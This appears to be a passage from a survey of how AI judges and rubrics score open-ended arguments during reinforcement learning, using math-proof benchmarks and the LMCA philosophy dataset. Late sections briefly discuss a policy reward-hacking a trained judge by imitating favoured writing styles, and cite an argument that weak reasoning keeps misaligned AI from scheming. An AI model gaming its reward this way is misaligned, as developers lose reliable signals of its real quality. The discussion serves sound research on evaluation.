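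GX-Chen and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with eight simulated judges, each of which accepted a single answer. Depending on the setting, six, three or one of the eight accepted the right answer, and the training algorithm had no information about which. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training or methods that rely on the most pessimistic scores. Given several attempts at each problem, the policy trained with ROSA also did better on new competition problems.

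ROSA keeps anything that at least one judge accepts, including bad arguments. If a third judge accepted C, the policy would also learn to write essays like C. In mathematics, a developer can check several attempts and keep the right one, but someone would have to read the philosophical essays to find the good ones. A researcher who wants a range of ideas to examine may find that reading acceptable.

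At least one judge must also accept B's argument. If they all reject it, B earns nothing under any of the possible rewards, and ROSA does nothing to preserve it. Adding more judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine leading models overlapped so much that the models were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

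## Ways of using a reference without requiring a match

A reference helps a judge catch mistakes, but training can turn a small penalty for departing from the reference into a large one. To try to keep the benefit without the penalty, a developer can tell the judge to accept other approaches, supply several references, rewrite the reference to suit each response, remove criteria that a good response doesn't need, or have the judge count errors instead of matching the response to the reference point by point. Most measurements of these methods come from mathematical proofs.

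### Telling the judge to accept other approaches

The simplest design adds a few sentences to the prompt. MathArena, a platform that tests language models on new mathematics problems, did this when grading proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the judges scored each proof from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme. If a proof used a different valid method, they had to "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints", meaning those with the same logical role, and award points accordingly. They were also instructed not to deduct points automatically for a missing step.

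Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, give a similar prompt with a reference solution. The prompt describes the reference as "an anchor for sufficiency, not exclusivity", meaning that following the reference is enough for full marks, but a proof can also earn them another way.

Mapping is harder for response B in the experience-machine example, because its conclusion differs from the reference's. On the ten-point rubric, B scored 5 because it lacked the standard conclusion and reply. The instruction doesn't determine whether B's modest conclusion and its account of the refusals play the same roles. One judge might decide that they do and give B 10, while another might find no equivalents and leave it at 5.

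MathArena's prompt also allows only partial credit for a wrong final answer if the problem has a unique correct answer. A judge that treated "hedonism is false" as the unique correct answer would apply this rule to B.

The marking schemes still mattered despite the instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview wrote them from several reference solutions, so they could cover more than one method, but some of the first versions were so rigid that they excluded minor variations of valid approaches. The MathArena team significantly revised most of the schemes by hand, but found after grading that small problems of phrasing had still often misled the judges.

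The prompt was also stricter about proofs that solve a geometry problem by long calculation. For most of the credit, the judge could award only full marks, one point less, or zero, and two minor mistakes meant zero. Such proofs can run to pages of algebra, which is a good reason to be careful. But unfamiliar philosophical arguments are also hard to check, and a similar rule would make them a riskier choice for the policy.

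### Whether the wording makes a difference

None of these studies removes the instruction about other methods while keeping everything else the same. *QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) has the closest comparison. To choose a judge for training a small model to write olympiad proofs, it tested five prompts on 438 human-graded proofs of 22 problems. The judge was GPT-OSS-20B, and every prompt included a marking scheme.

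GRPO depends on how a response compares with others in its group, so the researchers measured errors in the same way. Let r_ij be the judge's score for proof j of problem i, and h_ij the human score. The bars denote averages over all the proofs of that problem:

$$\text{error} = \text{mean}\left|\,(r_{ij} - \bar{r}_i) - (h_{ij} - \bar{h}_i)\,\right|$$

A judge that gave every proof one point too many would have an error of zero. These were the results on the seven-point scale:

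| Prompt | Main instruction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| OPC | Follow the scheme exactly | 1.57 |
| Simple | Compare the proof with the scheme's checkpoints | 1.56 |
| ProofBench | Treat the scheme as advice, and map other valid methods to it | 1.43 |
| GIMO | Check every step and report all errors and gaps | 1.36 |
| ProofBench Strict | Follow the scheme, but map other valid methods to it | 1.21 |

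The two ProofBench prompts differ in only a few phrases. The ordinary version includes an instruction not to penalise a proof just for using different lemmas or a correct shortcut, which the strict version omits. Removing some of the tolerant wording seems to have made the judge more accurate. But the most rigid prompt, OPC, had the largest error, so strictness alone can't explain the result. OPC also differs from the others in many ways besides strictness.

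It is unclear which rule the strict prompt contained. Qu and colleagues write that it has the judge reject solutions that deviate from the rubric, but the printed text still includes an instruction to give credit for other valid methods. It also includes an instruction to "auto-penalize" a missing rubric step, where MathArena's nearly identical sentence has "do not auto-penalize". The difference may be a misprint.

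An average error also can't show what happened to unusual proofs. Suppose 5% of the proofs are sound but unusual. If the strict prompt increased the error on these by 2 points and reduced it by 0.34 on the rest, the average would still fall by about 0.22, as it did here. A developer could reasonably choose the strict prompt and make the novelty penalty worse without noticing.

The researchers also tried adding a reference proof to the strict prompt. This slightly increased the error for all three judges they tested, for example from 1.19 to 1.26 for GPT-OSS-20B. In this test they compared the judges with Gemini 3 Pro instead of people, so the result partly depends on how Gemini judges proofs. But Ma and colleagues also found that adding the reference solution to a marking scheme reduced error for only one of six judges, o3. Once a rubric contains the main points of a reference, showing the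 judge the full text may add little.

Qu and colleagues trained their model with the strict prompt and no reference proof. Its score on ProofBench, a set of competition problems, rose from 33.3% to 44.9%, so the reward was accurate enough to be useful. The trained model had a strong tendency to use long calculations in geometry. The researchers think this probably reflects what current reinforcement learning encourages, but they did not measure whether training had reduced the variety of the model's methods.

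### How prompts trade one error for the other

Mahdavi and colleagues report results that separate the two kinds of error. They used 429 of the proofs that Ma and colleagues' experts had graded, and counted a proof as correct if it scored at least 6 out of 7. Each verdict was the majority of five judgments. They report precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) and recall (the share of correct proofs that the judge accepted). The table converts these into approximate error rates using the share of all the proofs that were correct, about 22%, which follows from their other figures.

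| Judge | Prompt | Correct proofs rejected | Incorrect proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | General | 13% | 48% |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC | 9% | 40% |
| Qwen3-30B | OPC with a rubric | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B | GIMO | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | General | 33% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC | 21% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OPC with a rubric | 20% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GIMO | 74% | 0.4% |

With the weaker judge, the rubric greatly reduced false acceptances but increased false rejections. With the stronger judge, it slightly reduced false acceptances and left false rejections about the same. So a rubric doesn't necessarily make a judge reject more good work, at least when the judge can follow the proof.

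The choice of prompt mattered much more than the rubric did. The GIMO prompt counts a proof as correct only if every step is rigorously justified, and with this prompt GPT-OSS-120B rejected about three-quarters of the correct proofs. The table doesn't show whether proofs that used unusual methods were rejected more often.

Mahdavi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-30B to judge proofs, using about 3,000 human-labeled examples. When they trained and tested it without a rubric, it rejected 34% of the correct proofs in the table's dataset and accepted 7% of the incorrect ones. With a rubric in both training and testing, the figures were 24% and 6%. On a harder set of 204 proofs, however, the judge without a rubric was more precise. Training also didn't clearly improve precision on problems whose final answers the researchers could check. They suspect the judge mainly learned to detect features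 such as missing justifications, rather than become better at mathematics.

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. In one widely used set of proofs, the researchers tried a rule that marked a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", and otherwise correct if the proof contained a row of dashes. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. A philosophy judge could also appear accurate by recognising a polished style.

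A reference doesn't always prevent false acceptances either. On two very hard olympiad problems, GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 proofs, all of them wrong. Neither showing it a correct solution nor taking the majority of five verdicts fixed this. One accepted proof gave the right answer but relied on a false one-to-one correspondence. It equated the number of circular arrangements, in which a special point could occupy any of n + 1 positions, with the number of lists that ignored that position. GPT-5 called the counting clear and noted that the conclusion matched the known answer. Response C also combines an expected conclusion with an invalid step.

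### Combining verdicts

MathArena used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges. If their scores were within about a point of each other, the proof received the lowest score. Otherwise, each judge was given all three evaluations and scored the proof again, and the lowest new score counted. The team chose the lowest score because it had found judges too generous.

In a simpler version, three independent judges each pass or fail a response. Each wrongly accepts 30% of bad responses and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. If a response has to pass all three, false acceptances fall to 2.7%, but false rejections rise to 27.1%. Real judges share many of their mistakes, so both changes would be smaller.

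Mahdavi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they split proofs into steps and accepted a proof only if the judge approved every step. With GPT-OSS-120B, false acceptances fell from about 8% to 1%, and false rejections rose from 21% to 64%.

Averaging is safer for an argument like B's, because one judge that gives it no credit can't decide the result alone. In *RefGrader*, averaging four grading methods gave an error of 1.11 points on one set of proofs, compared with 1.19 for the best single method. Averaging would not help if all the judges were biased toward the standard argument. MathArena's team also reviewed every solution by hand, which a developer could do for only a small sample during training.

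### Choosing among several references

A single reference shows one way to answer a question. *RefGrader* describes a five-step method that collects many solutions from a mathematics forum and chooses one to suit the response:

1. A model groups the solutions by their main ideas and picks a representative of each group.
2. It finds the group most similar to the response.
3. It divides that group's representative into two to five main ideas and the smaller steps that support them.
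4. It writes a rubric that distributes seven points among the main ideas.
5. It looks for errors in the response and grades it with the rubric.

The researchers graded two sets of proofs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the results with human grades. One set came from MathArena and the other from problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad (the IMO Shortlist). The table gives the average error on a seven-point scale.

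| Method | MathArena | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Nearest reference, no rubric | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Nearest reference and a rubric | 1.49 | 1.26 |
| Rubric with more points for ideas that are harder to find | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| Rubric based on intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |
| Both changes to the rubric | 1.50 | 1.36 |

The nearest reference helped only a little until a model turned it into a rubric. Grading each proof several times and averaging the grades didn't produce the same improvement, so the extra computing alone can't explain it. No experiment tested the method with one fixed reference for every response, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from having several references.

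Most of the improvement seems to have come from lower scores for weak proofs. Without a reference, the judge almost never gave less than 3 points, even to proofs that made no progress. All the methods were already good at recognising complete proofs. The researchers don't report false rejections separately or test unusual proofs on their own.

The rubrics based on intermediate results give credit for proving the same or an equivalent statement by any method. They did about as well as the other rubrics or better, so a rubric can be less tied to one method without becoming less accurate. For the experience machine, such a criterion could be "establishes how much evidence the refusals provide about hedonism", which both A and B could meet.

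The method works less well when no group is close to the response, because the matching prompt gives the model no way to report this. The model must choose the group that shares the most opening ideas with the response, breaking ties first by the number of ideas in the same order and then by position in the list. A response that shares no main ideas with any group would therefore be matched with the first group in the list.

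The grading rules would then put that response at a disadvantage. An incomplete step on the expected route can earn partial credit, but an incomplete alternative step earns none, "even if the core insight is correct". A judge that considered B's argument incomplete could therefore give it nothing for its main idea. The grader also has to mark contradictions of the reference as errors, because it assumes that the reference is correct. This makes sense for a proof that someone has checked, but it would count against B's conclusion.

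The assumption needs care even in mathematics, because the grouping prompt keeps any forum post that is clearly an attempt at a solution, including ones that may be wrong. A developer who collected essays on Nozick this way would have no reliable method for removing the bad ones.

A simple improvement would be to let the model answer "no close match" for a response, which would then go to a judge without a reference or to an expert. The judge's own preferences would still affect the score, but the response wouldn't be scored against a rubric written for a different argument.

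### A rubric with more than one path

Another option is to put the alternatives into one rubric. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a geometry problem has two lists of checkpoints, each worth seven points. One follows a general theorem, and the other follows a direct calculation of angles. If the judge scores a response on every path and keeps the best result, the reward is

$$r = \max_k \sum_j w_{kj}\, c_{kj}$$

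where w_kj is the weight of criterion j on path k, and c_kj is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the developer adds a second path to the experience-machine rubric. It gives one point each for defining hedonism and describing the machine, three for showing that many people may have judged a different case, two for limiting the conclusion accordingly, and three for valid reasoning. A scores 10 on the standard path, B scores 10 on the new one, and C still scores 7. B no longer loses points for novelty, and A doesn't lose any either, as it would if the developer merged the rubrics into one list.

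Once the paths exist, using them takes little extra work, since the judge can check them all in one reading. But someone has to think of them first. A sound essay with a third argument would probably still score 5, for the definition, the description and the valid reasoning. Each new path also gives a weak essay another chance to receive credit by mistake.

### Rewriting the reference to fit the response

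In *RevisEval* (2024), a language model improves each response, and the judge uses the revised version as the reference for that response. The judge agreed with human ratings more closely this way than with a fixed reference or no reference. Agreement combines errors from scoring too high and too low, so it doesn't show whether sound but unusual responses benefited.

For B, a good reviser would keep the argument and perhaps add a sentence about how many people misunderstood the case. B would then be close to its reference and score highly. For C, the reviser would have to replace the inference from what most people value to what is valuable. That change might affect only one sentence, so a judge that scored overall similarity would still rate C highly. The score would need to depend on how serious the corrections were, not on how much text had changed.

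A separate revision could therefore preserve B's argument better than the merged answer in *Compute as Teacher* would.

The method depends on the reviser. If the reviser treats hedonism as false, it may "correct" B's conclusion, and the novelty penalty will return. If it misses C's mistake, the mistake will appear in both texts, and comparing them won't reveal it. The method also takes a lot of computation in training. With 16 responses to each prompt, the developer needs 16 revisions as well as 16 judgments, and has to repeat them whenever the policy writes new responses.

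### Removing criteria that a good response can violate

*Rubrics on Trial* proposes a test for each criterion in a rubric. A model writes the best response it can while violating the criterion. If that response is as good as one that meets the criterion, the criterion is unnecessary and the developer removes it.

Take an invented rubric for proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. One criterion is "multiplies a finite list of primes together and adds one", which describes Euclid's proof. To test it, a model looks for a good proof that does something else. It could use the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, where each is one more than 2 raised to a power of two:

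$$F_n = 2^{2^n} + 1, \qquad F_0 F_1 \cdots F_{n-1} = F_n - 2$$

Any number that divides both F_n and an earlier term must also divide 2. All the terms are odd, so no two of them share a prime factor. The sequence is infinite and each term has at least one prime factor, so there are infinitely many primes. The proof is complete without Euclid's step, so the test removes the criterion.

Another criterion might be "gives an argument that covers every finite list of primes". A response could violate it by showing only that the first hundred primes are not all of them. That would not prove the theorem, so the criterion stays.

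In the experience-machine rubric, B is already a strong response that fails two criteria, the standard conclusion and the standard reply. If an independent judge rates B as highly as A, the test removes both criteria. The other three are worth five points in total, and A and B each earn five while C earns two, which is the result the developer wants.

The independent judge has to rate B without relying on the criterion under test, so it needs to be good at assessing unfamiliar arguments. If it underrates B, the unnecessary criteria remain and B continues to lose points. If it overrates a weak alternative, the test may remove a useful criterion and increase false acceptances. The model also has to generate the alternative first.

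Testing criteria one at a time can also leave a rubric that accepts essays with no reasons. Suppose one criterion asks for a reason in favour of Nozick's conclusion and another asks for a reason against it. A good essay can omit either, so the test could remove both. Replacing them with a single criterion, "gives a good reason for its conclusion", would be better.

Most of the work happens before training. A rubric with ten criteria needs at least ten alternative responses and ten comparisons. After that, the judge has fewer criteria to check for each response. Tkachenko and colleagues also pruned misleading criteria in *Rubricon*, so some of the same work could serve both approaches.

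### Counting errors instead of matching points

In *When Rubrics Fail*, the judge counts a response's errors instead of checking for expected merits. The tests used images. Two good pictures of a street can look quite different, but a hand with six fingers is usually a mistake in any picture.

This could work well for the experience machine. A and B would tie because neither has an error, and C would score lower because of its one error, an invalid inference. The judge would not need a list of every good argument.

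However, a response can avoid errors by saying very little. "Philosophers disagree about the experience machine" contains no mistake, so it would tie with A and B. A developer would need a minimum standard for content. Requiring responses to cover the main points would bring back the original problem, so it would be safer to require a clear conclusion and at least one reason for it.

People also agree less about what counts as an error in philosophy. A judge that accepts Nozick's conclusion might count B's disagreement with it as a mistake. Similarly, the judge in Kumar and colleagues' tests probably counted harmless differences from a reference summary as errors.

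Under the GIMO prompt, a judge's main task is to find every problem in a proof, so the results give some idea of what happens when a judge looks for errors in written arguments. In Mahdavi's tests, the prompt produced few false acceptances but many false rejections, partly because one unjustified step was enough to fail a proof. Counting errors and comparing the totals would be less severe, and in Qu's test of relative scores, GIMO had the second-lowest error of the five prompts. But new arguments usually need more explanation than familiar ones, so a judge that counts every unstated assumption might still penalise them more.

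### Comparing the designs

A developer can combine these designs, for example by removing unnecessary criteria, adding alternative paths, and telling the judge to consider arguments that none of the paths covers.

| Design | Evidence | Error it mainly reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to accept other approaches | No test isolates it; Qu and colleagues found that a stricter prompt had a lower overall error | Intended to reduce false rejections | Almost none |
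| Several references | Average error fell from 2.32 to 1.26 points in *RefGrader*, with no comparison against one fixed reference | Mostly excessive scores for weak proofs | Collecting references; two model calls per response once the rubrics exist |
| Rubric with several paths | An example from Qu and colleagues, with no separate test | False rejections of arguments that someone anticipated | Finding and writing the paths |
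| Reference rewritten for each response | Better overall agreement with human ratings in *RevisEval* | Unclear, because agreement combines both errors | One revision per response |
| Removing unnecessary criteria | No known test on philosophical arguments | Intended to reduce false rejections | At least one alternative response and one comparison per criterion |
| Counting errors | Tests on images; a related prompt for proofs reduced false acceptances and increased false rejections | False acceptances, if the judge can find the errors | A careful reading of each response |

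## Scoring the argument instead of the conclusion

Response B in the experience-machine example loses points when a judge compares it with an answer written in advance. Cooper and colleagues avoid this comparison by giving raters a narrower task. The rater reads a text that takes a position and one argument against it, then decides how much damage the argument does, without having to decide whether the position is true.

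They illustrate this with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. If Alice proposes the theory, Bob could object that it seems wrong to harm one person to save several others, or that the theory runs into trouble when amounts of well-being are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central, and that the second hardly matters if Alice has said she is discussing only finite cases. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often recognise the same arguments as important.

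### What the experts rate

By August 2026, the researchers' dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), had 560 position texts, 1,461 critiques arguing against them and 2,140 expert ratings. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the first version, from September 2025, language models wrote about half of the critiques. The researchers picked some of these because the best AI judges disagreed about them.

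Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

| Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the attacked claims were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what the critique means |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
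| Single issue | Whether the critique makes one point or several independent ones |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The product of centrality and strength measures how far the critique refutes the position as a whole. If a reader believes the position with probability p, a critique with centrality c and strength s should lower that probability to

$$p_{\text{new}} = p\,(1 - c\,s)$$

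Suppose a position is that Z is true because either X or Y would make it true. X and Y are independent and each is 50% likely, so Z is 75% likely. If X were false, Z would be only 50% likely, so a critique of X has a centrality of 1/3. A critique that fully refutes X has a strength of 1 and lowers Z to 50%. A critique that makes X half as likely has a strength of 0.5 and lowers Z to 62.5%.

Raters often assign the two scores differently. One may see a critique as a weak attack on a central claim, while another sees it as a strong attack on a minor one. The researchers therefore compare only the product of the two scores. Raters start from this product when giving the overall rating, then adjust for insight, clarity and errors.

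Several of the rubric's rules affect how novelty counts. An appeal to authority adds nothing to strength, so "most philosophers think dualism is false" scores zero as an objection to dualism. A critique doesn't lose strength if the rater already knew it. Originality can earn a little credit as insight, and the rubric has no list of expected arguments.

Suppose the position text is the one-paragraph reference on Nozick. B is then scored as a critique of the standard view instead of being checked against it. B disputes the claim that the refusals show that reality is good in itself. The paragraph depends heavily on that claim, so the centrality might be 0.9. But B casts doubt on only about a third of the refusals, so its strength might be 0.35 and the product about 0.3. B gets credit for what it shows and isn't penalized for leaving out the standard argument.

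That score is much lower than the 0.8 that the invented experts gave B as an essay, because LMCA measures damage to a position. A sound argument for a modest conclusion therefore gets a modest score. For example, the four raters who gave a critique of approval voting at most 0.35 overall gave it between 0.96 and 1 for correctness. A developer who used the overall rating as a reward would teach the policy to look for decisive objections, which is a useful skill but different from reasoning soundly.

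Another possibility is to treat each essay as the position and look for the most damaging critique of it. C would do badly, because most people also value wealth, which undermines its inference. B would do better. A critic could point out that most of the people who refused had accepted Nozick's set-up, but B claims only that the headline figure overstates the support. The published work on LMCA doesn't test this kind of reward. The reward would also favour cautious essays, since an essay that claims very little is hard to damage.

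### The Aunt Dahlia argument

One position in LMCA concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that no set of purely factual premises can establish a moral conclusion. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

1. Aunt Dahlia thinks that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry her.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look factual. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought", but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes and could be true even if Bertie had no duty to marry anyone. Three experts gave this critique overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05.

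Another critique is that the second premise already contains the "ought". The argument works only if that premise means, among other things, that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do. This is a moral claim, so the argument doesn't bridge the gap. The same experts rated this critique 0.95, 1 and 1.

Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9. It noted in its reasoning that the first premise is grammatically a description of a belief, which is nearly the reason the critique fails. But it then concluded that the premise "smuggles in" moral content and called this a well-known fallacy. Many attempts to get an "ought" from an "is" do hide a moral claim in a premise, but this one hides it in the other premise. Opus seems to have matched the argument to a familiar pattern without checking that the pattern applied.

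This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, although Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical kind of failure. It resembles the undeserved credit that C received for covering the standard points. Opus had no reference answer here, so a judge can over-credit a familiar-sounding argument even without one. The example doesn't show that Opus would underrate an unfamiliar argument, because the paper gives Opus's response only to the bad critique.

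### Current scores

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The best possible ratings would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy.

Cooper and colleagues combine LMCA with two other benchmarks in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA has a weight of 60%. ACCoRD, a consistency test, and a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory have 20% each. If a model could score 100 on those two, the ceiling for the index would be 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

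On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. The best scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the researchers loosely estimated that LMCA would start to saturate about a year later. Models had already nearly saturated the decision-theory questions, and Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly.

A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good judgment of open-ended work. Opus 5, for example, scored near chance on the pairs of research proposals in *TASTE*. A correlation, like an overall error rate, can also hide a novelty penalty if unusual arguments are rare in the dataset.

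### Rated examples as a new reference

LMCA also provides a way to score arguments that no expert has rated. Suppose a position has three rated critiques, and a model writes a fourth. A judge model receives the rubric, the three critiques and their ratings, and rates the fourth. Cooper and colleagues report that this produces fairly accurate ratings.

The examples differ from a reference answer in an important way. They come with ratings, and many of the ratings are low, so a new critique doesn't earn a high score just by resembling one of them. But the examples could still affect a new argument unfairly. Suppose the three critiques of the Nozick paragraph are:

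| Critique | Rating (invented) |
|---|---|
| The machine might break down | 0.1 |
| People may simply prefer the life they already have | 0.6 |
| Many philosophers accept hedonism | 0 |

B also mentions breakdowns, but as evidence that people weren't judging the case Nozick described. A judge that matched critiques by topic might score B close to 0.1, and one that took the second critique as the model of a good objection might mark B down for differing from it.

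The examples may also help some arguments more than others. A judge shown the correct objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument, with its rating of 1, can more easily work out why the other objection fails. Cooper and colleagues found that examples could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some errors of this kind. A correct objection unlike any of the examples would benefit less.

There is only indirect evidence on how large these effects are. Lail and Markham's results suggest that examples mainly teach the judge how to use the scale, but their examples answered different questions, whereas the examples here attack the same position. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that scores moved towards the mark attached to a reference. If rated examples have the same effect, they would often lower the score of a good new argument, because the average overall rating in the first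 version of LMCA was only a little above 0.3 and many positions had only bad critiques.

LMCA could support a direct test in which a researcher hides one expert-rated critique at a time and has the judge rate it using the others as examples. The researcher would then compare the judge's errors on critiques that repeat an objection from the examples with its errors on equally good critiques that don't. Repeating the test with examples from other positions would show how much of the difference came from the examples' content. However, the experts usually rated critiques of the same position one after another, so earlier critiques may have influenced their ratings too.

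### Relying on one expert

Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques and was the only rater for more than half of the 1,461. A model could therefore score well partly by learning Cooper's taste.

The first version of the dataset includes evidence against the strongest form of this worry. The table shows the average distance of three other experts from Cooper's first ratings, and GPT-5's distance on the same critiques. The overall rating counts for half of each distance and the other scales count for the rest, with the product of centrality and strength replacing those two separate ratings.

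| Expert | Critiques rated | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Linh Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The other experts agreed with Cooper more than GPT-5 did, so the ratings reflect more than one person's taste.

In a separate test, four to six experts rated 52 critiques independently, then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. Their first ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, and their last ratings by 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed from it by 0.169. This comparison favors the experts, because each expert's final ratings are part of the average. Discussion can also produce agreement through social pressure, although the experts were told to change a rating only for reasons related to the argument itself.

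Experts with opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true could still agree closely on how strong the critique was. The method can work on contested questions only if such agreement is possible.

Raters agreed less when a critique relied on an intuition. For example, one critique attacks the view that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. It compares a person born without legs with one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper rated it 0.35 overall, while three others gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Many new philosophical arguments rest on invented cases like this one, so a single expert's rating may be least reliable for them.

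All the raters also worked on the same project and may share assumptions. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that other raters might have produced different results. If all of them undervalued some style of argument, their agreement wouldn't reveal it, and a judge trained on their ratings would learn to undervalue it too.

### A judge trained on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to teach an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate critiques as the experts do. The researchers asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and calculated the probability p(d) that it gave to each digit d. The rating is the average digit, weighted by those probabilities:

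$$\text{rating} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \; p(d)$$

The model doesn't write out reasoning, so the rating takes little compute and is the same every time. Training moved the probabilities towards digits near the expert's rating. The researchers didn't train on the average alone, because the model could then reach an average of 4.5 by putting half the probability on 0 and half on 9.

The error measure compares critiques of the same position. If the judge ranks two critiques in the opposite order from their expert ratings, the error is the difference between those ratings. Reversing critiques rated 0.9 and 0.2 adds 0.7 to the error, while reversing critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 adds only 0.02.

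The researchers divided the data into training and test sets in five different ways. After three passes through the training data, called epochs, the judge had improved on all five test sets and closed about half of the gap between the untrained model and Claude Opus 4.8. They continued training on one of the five divisions and got these errors on its test set:

| Training | English critiques | Mandarin translations |
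|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

The twelve-epoch judge learned from only 262 critiques, so even a small amount of expert rating helped a lot. In a separate small test, Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 when it reasoned before answering.

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test set, the untrained model gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, compared with 10% of equally bad critiques written by people. The trained judge gave no bad critique such a high score. The untrained model may have overrated fluent, confident writing. The dataset's creators had also used judge models to filter the model-written critiques, which may have left the ones that judges were especially likely to overrate.

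Lowering every score by the same amount wouldn't improve the order, so the judge did more than become stricter. The improvement also remained on rewritten critiques, so it didn't come only from memorised phrases. But the judge could still rely on features that survive rewriting.

We can learn little from these results about how judges score sound but unfamiliar arguments. Two critiques with the same expert rating add nothing to the error, whichever one the judge prefers. A judge could therefore have an error of zero even if it always scored a standard critique above an equally good novel one. The novelty penalty measures this preference, and GRPO can turn even a small preference into a large update because it divides by the spread of scores.

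A policy trained with this judge might also exploit the writing styles in the data. In the first version of LMCA, long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong and model-written ones were disproportionately weak. If the judge had learned this pattern, a policy could raise its reward by imitating the researchers' style. The judge's developers expect such reward hacking to be a major challenge. They describe training a policy against the judge as a natural next step, but no one appears to have reported doing so. It is therefore unknown whether the improvement in judging would lead to better arguments.

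Some people think developers shouldn't take that step. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, meaning their goals differ from what people intended. In this view, their weakness at philosophy-like reasoning is a large part of what keeps them from scheming, or deceiving people to pursue those goals. Supporters of improving this kind of reasoning accept the risk but expect the improvement to speed up safety research more than scheming. The dispute matters much more for using the judge as a reward than for using it to help people evaluate essays.

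### Checking for consistency

Some checks need neither a reference answer nor expert ratings. ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) asks separate copies of a model related questions and tests whether the answers fit together. For any claims A and B, for instance, the probabilities should satisfy

$$P(A) \ge P(A \text{ and } B)$$

A model shouldn't assign a probability of 60% to "hedonism is false" and 70% to "hedonism is false and contact with reality is good in itself". If it does, at least one of the answers is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing whether hedonism is true. The dataset has nearly 14,000 model-generated constraints of 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 of them, and only those count towards the Conceptual Reasoning Index.

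The check applies equally to standard and unusual views. A model that gives the two claims 90% and 80% passes, and so does one that gives them 30% and 20%. But a model can be consistent and wrong about everything. It can also pass some tests without evaluating the claims. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the rule above and the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial add up to 100%. It breaks the rule that P(A and B) and P(A and not B) add up to P(A), so a developer would need several kinds of constraint.

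Consistency checks also can't score a single essay, because they test a model's beliefs across many questions. They could expose a policy that argued for B's conclusion in an essay but gave incompatible probabilities elsewhere, though they wouldn't show whether B's argument is good.

### Counterexamples and repairs

A counterexample can refute a general claim even if no one has thought of it before. Gettier's cases refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief in this way. The same method works against C, because its inference would also prove that people who don't value wealth are mistaken.

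*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested whether language models can use the method repeatedly. It started with simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model looked for a case that the definition got wrong, another revised the definition, and they repeated these steps. Claude Opus 4.5 also judged whether each counterexample was valid.

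Some counterexamples were good. A model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing. All five human raters and Opus accepted this case. Another counterexample was children's make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it as a game and mentioned developmental psychologists and game theorists in support, but four of the five raters rejected it. This kind of appeal to experts would earn nothing for strength under the LMCA rubric.

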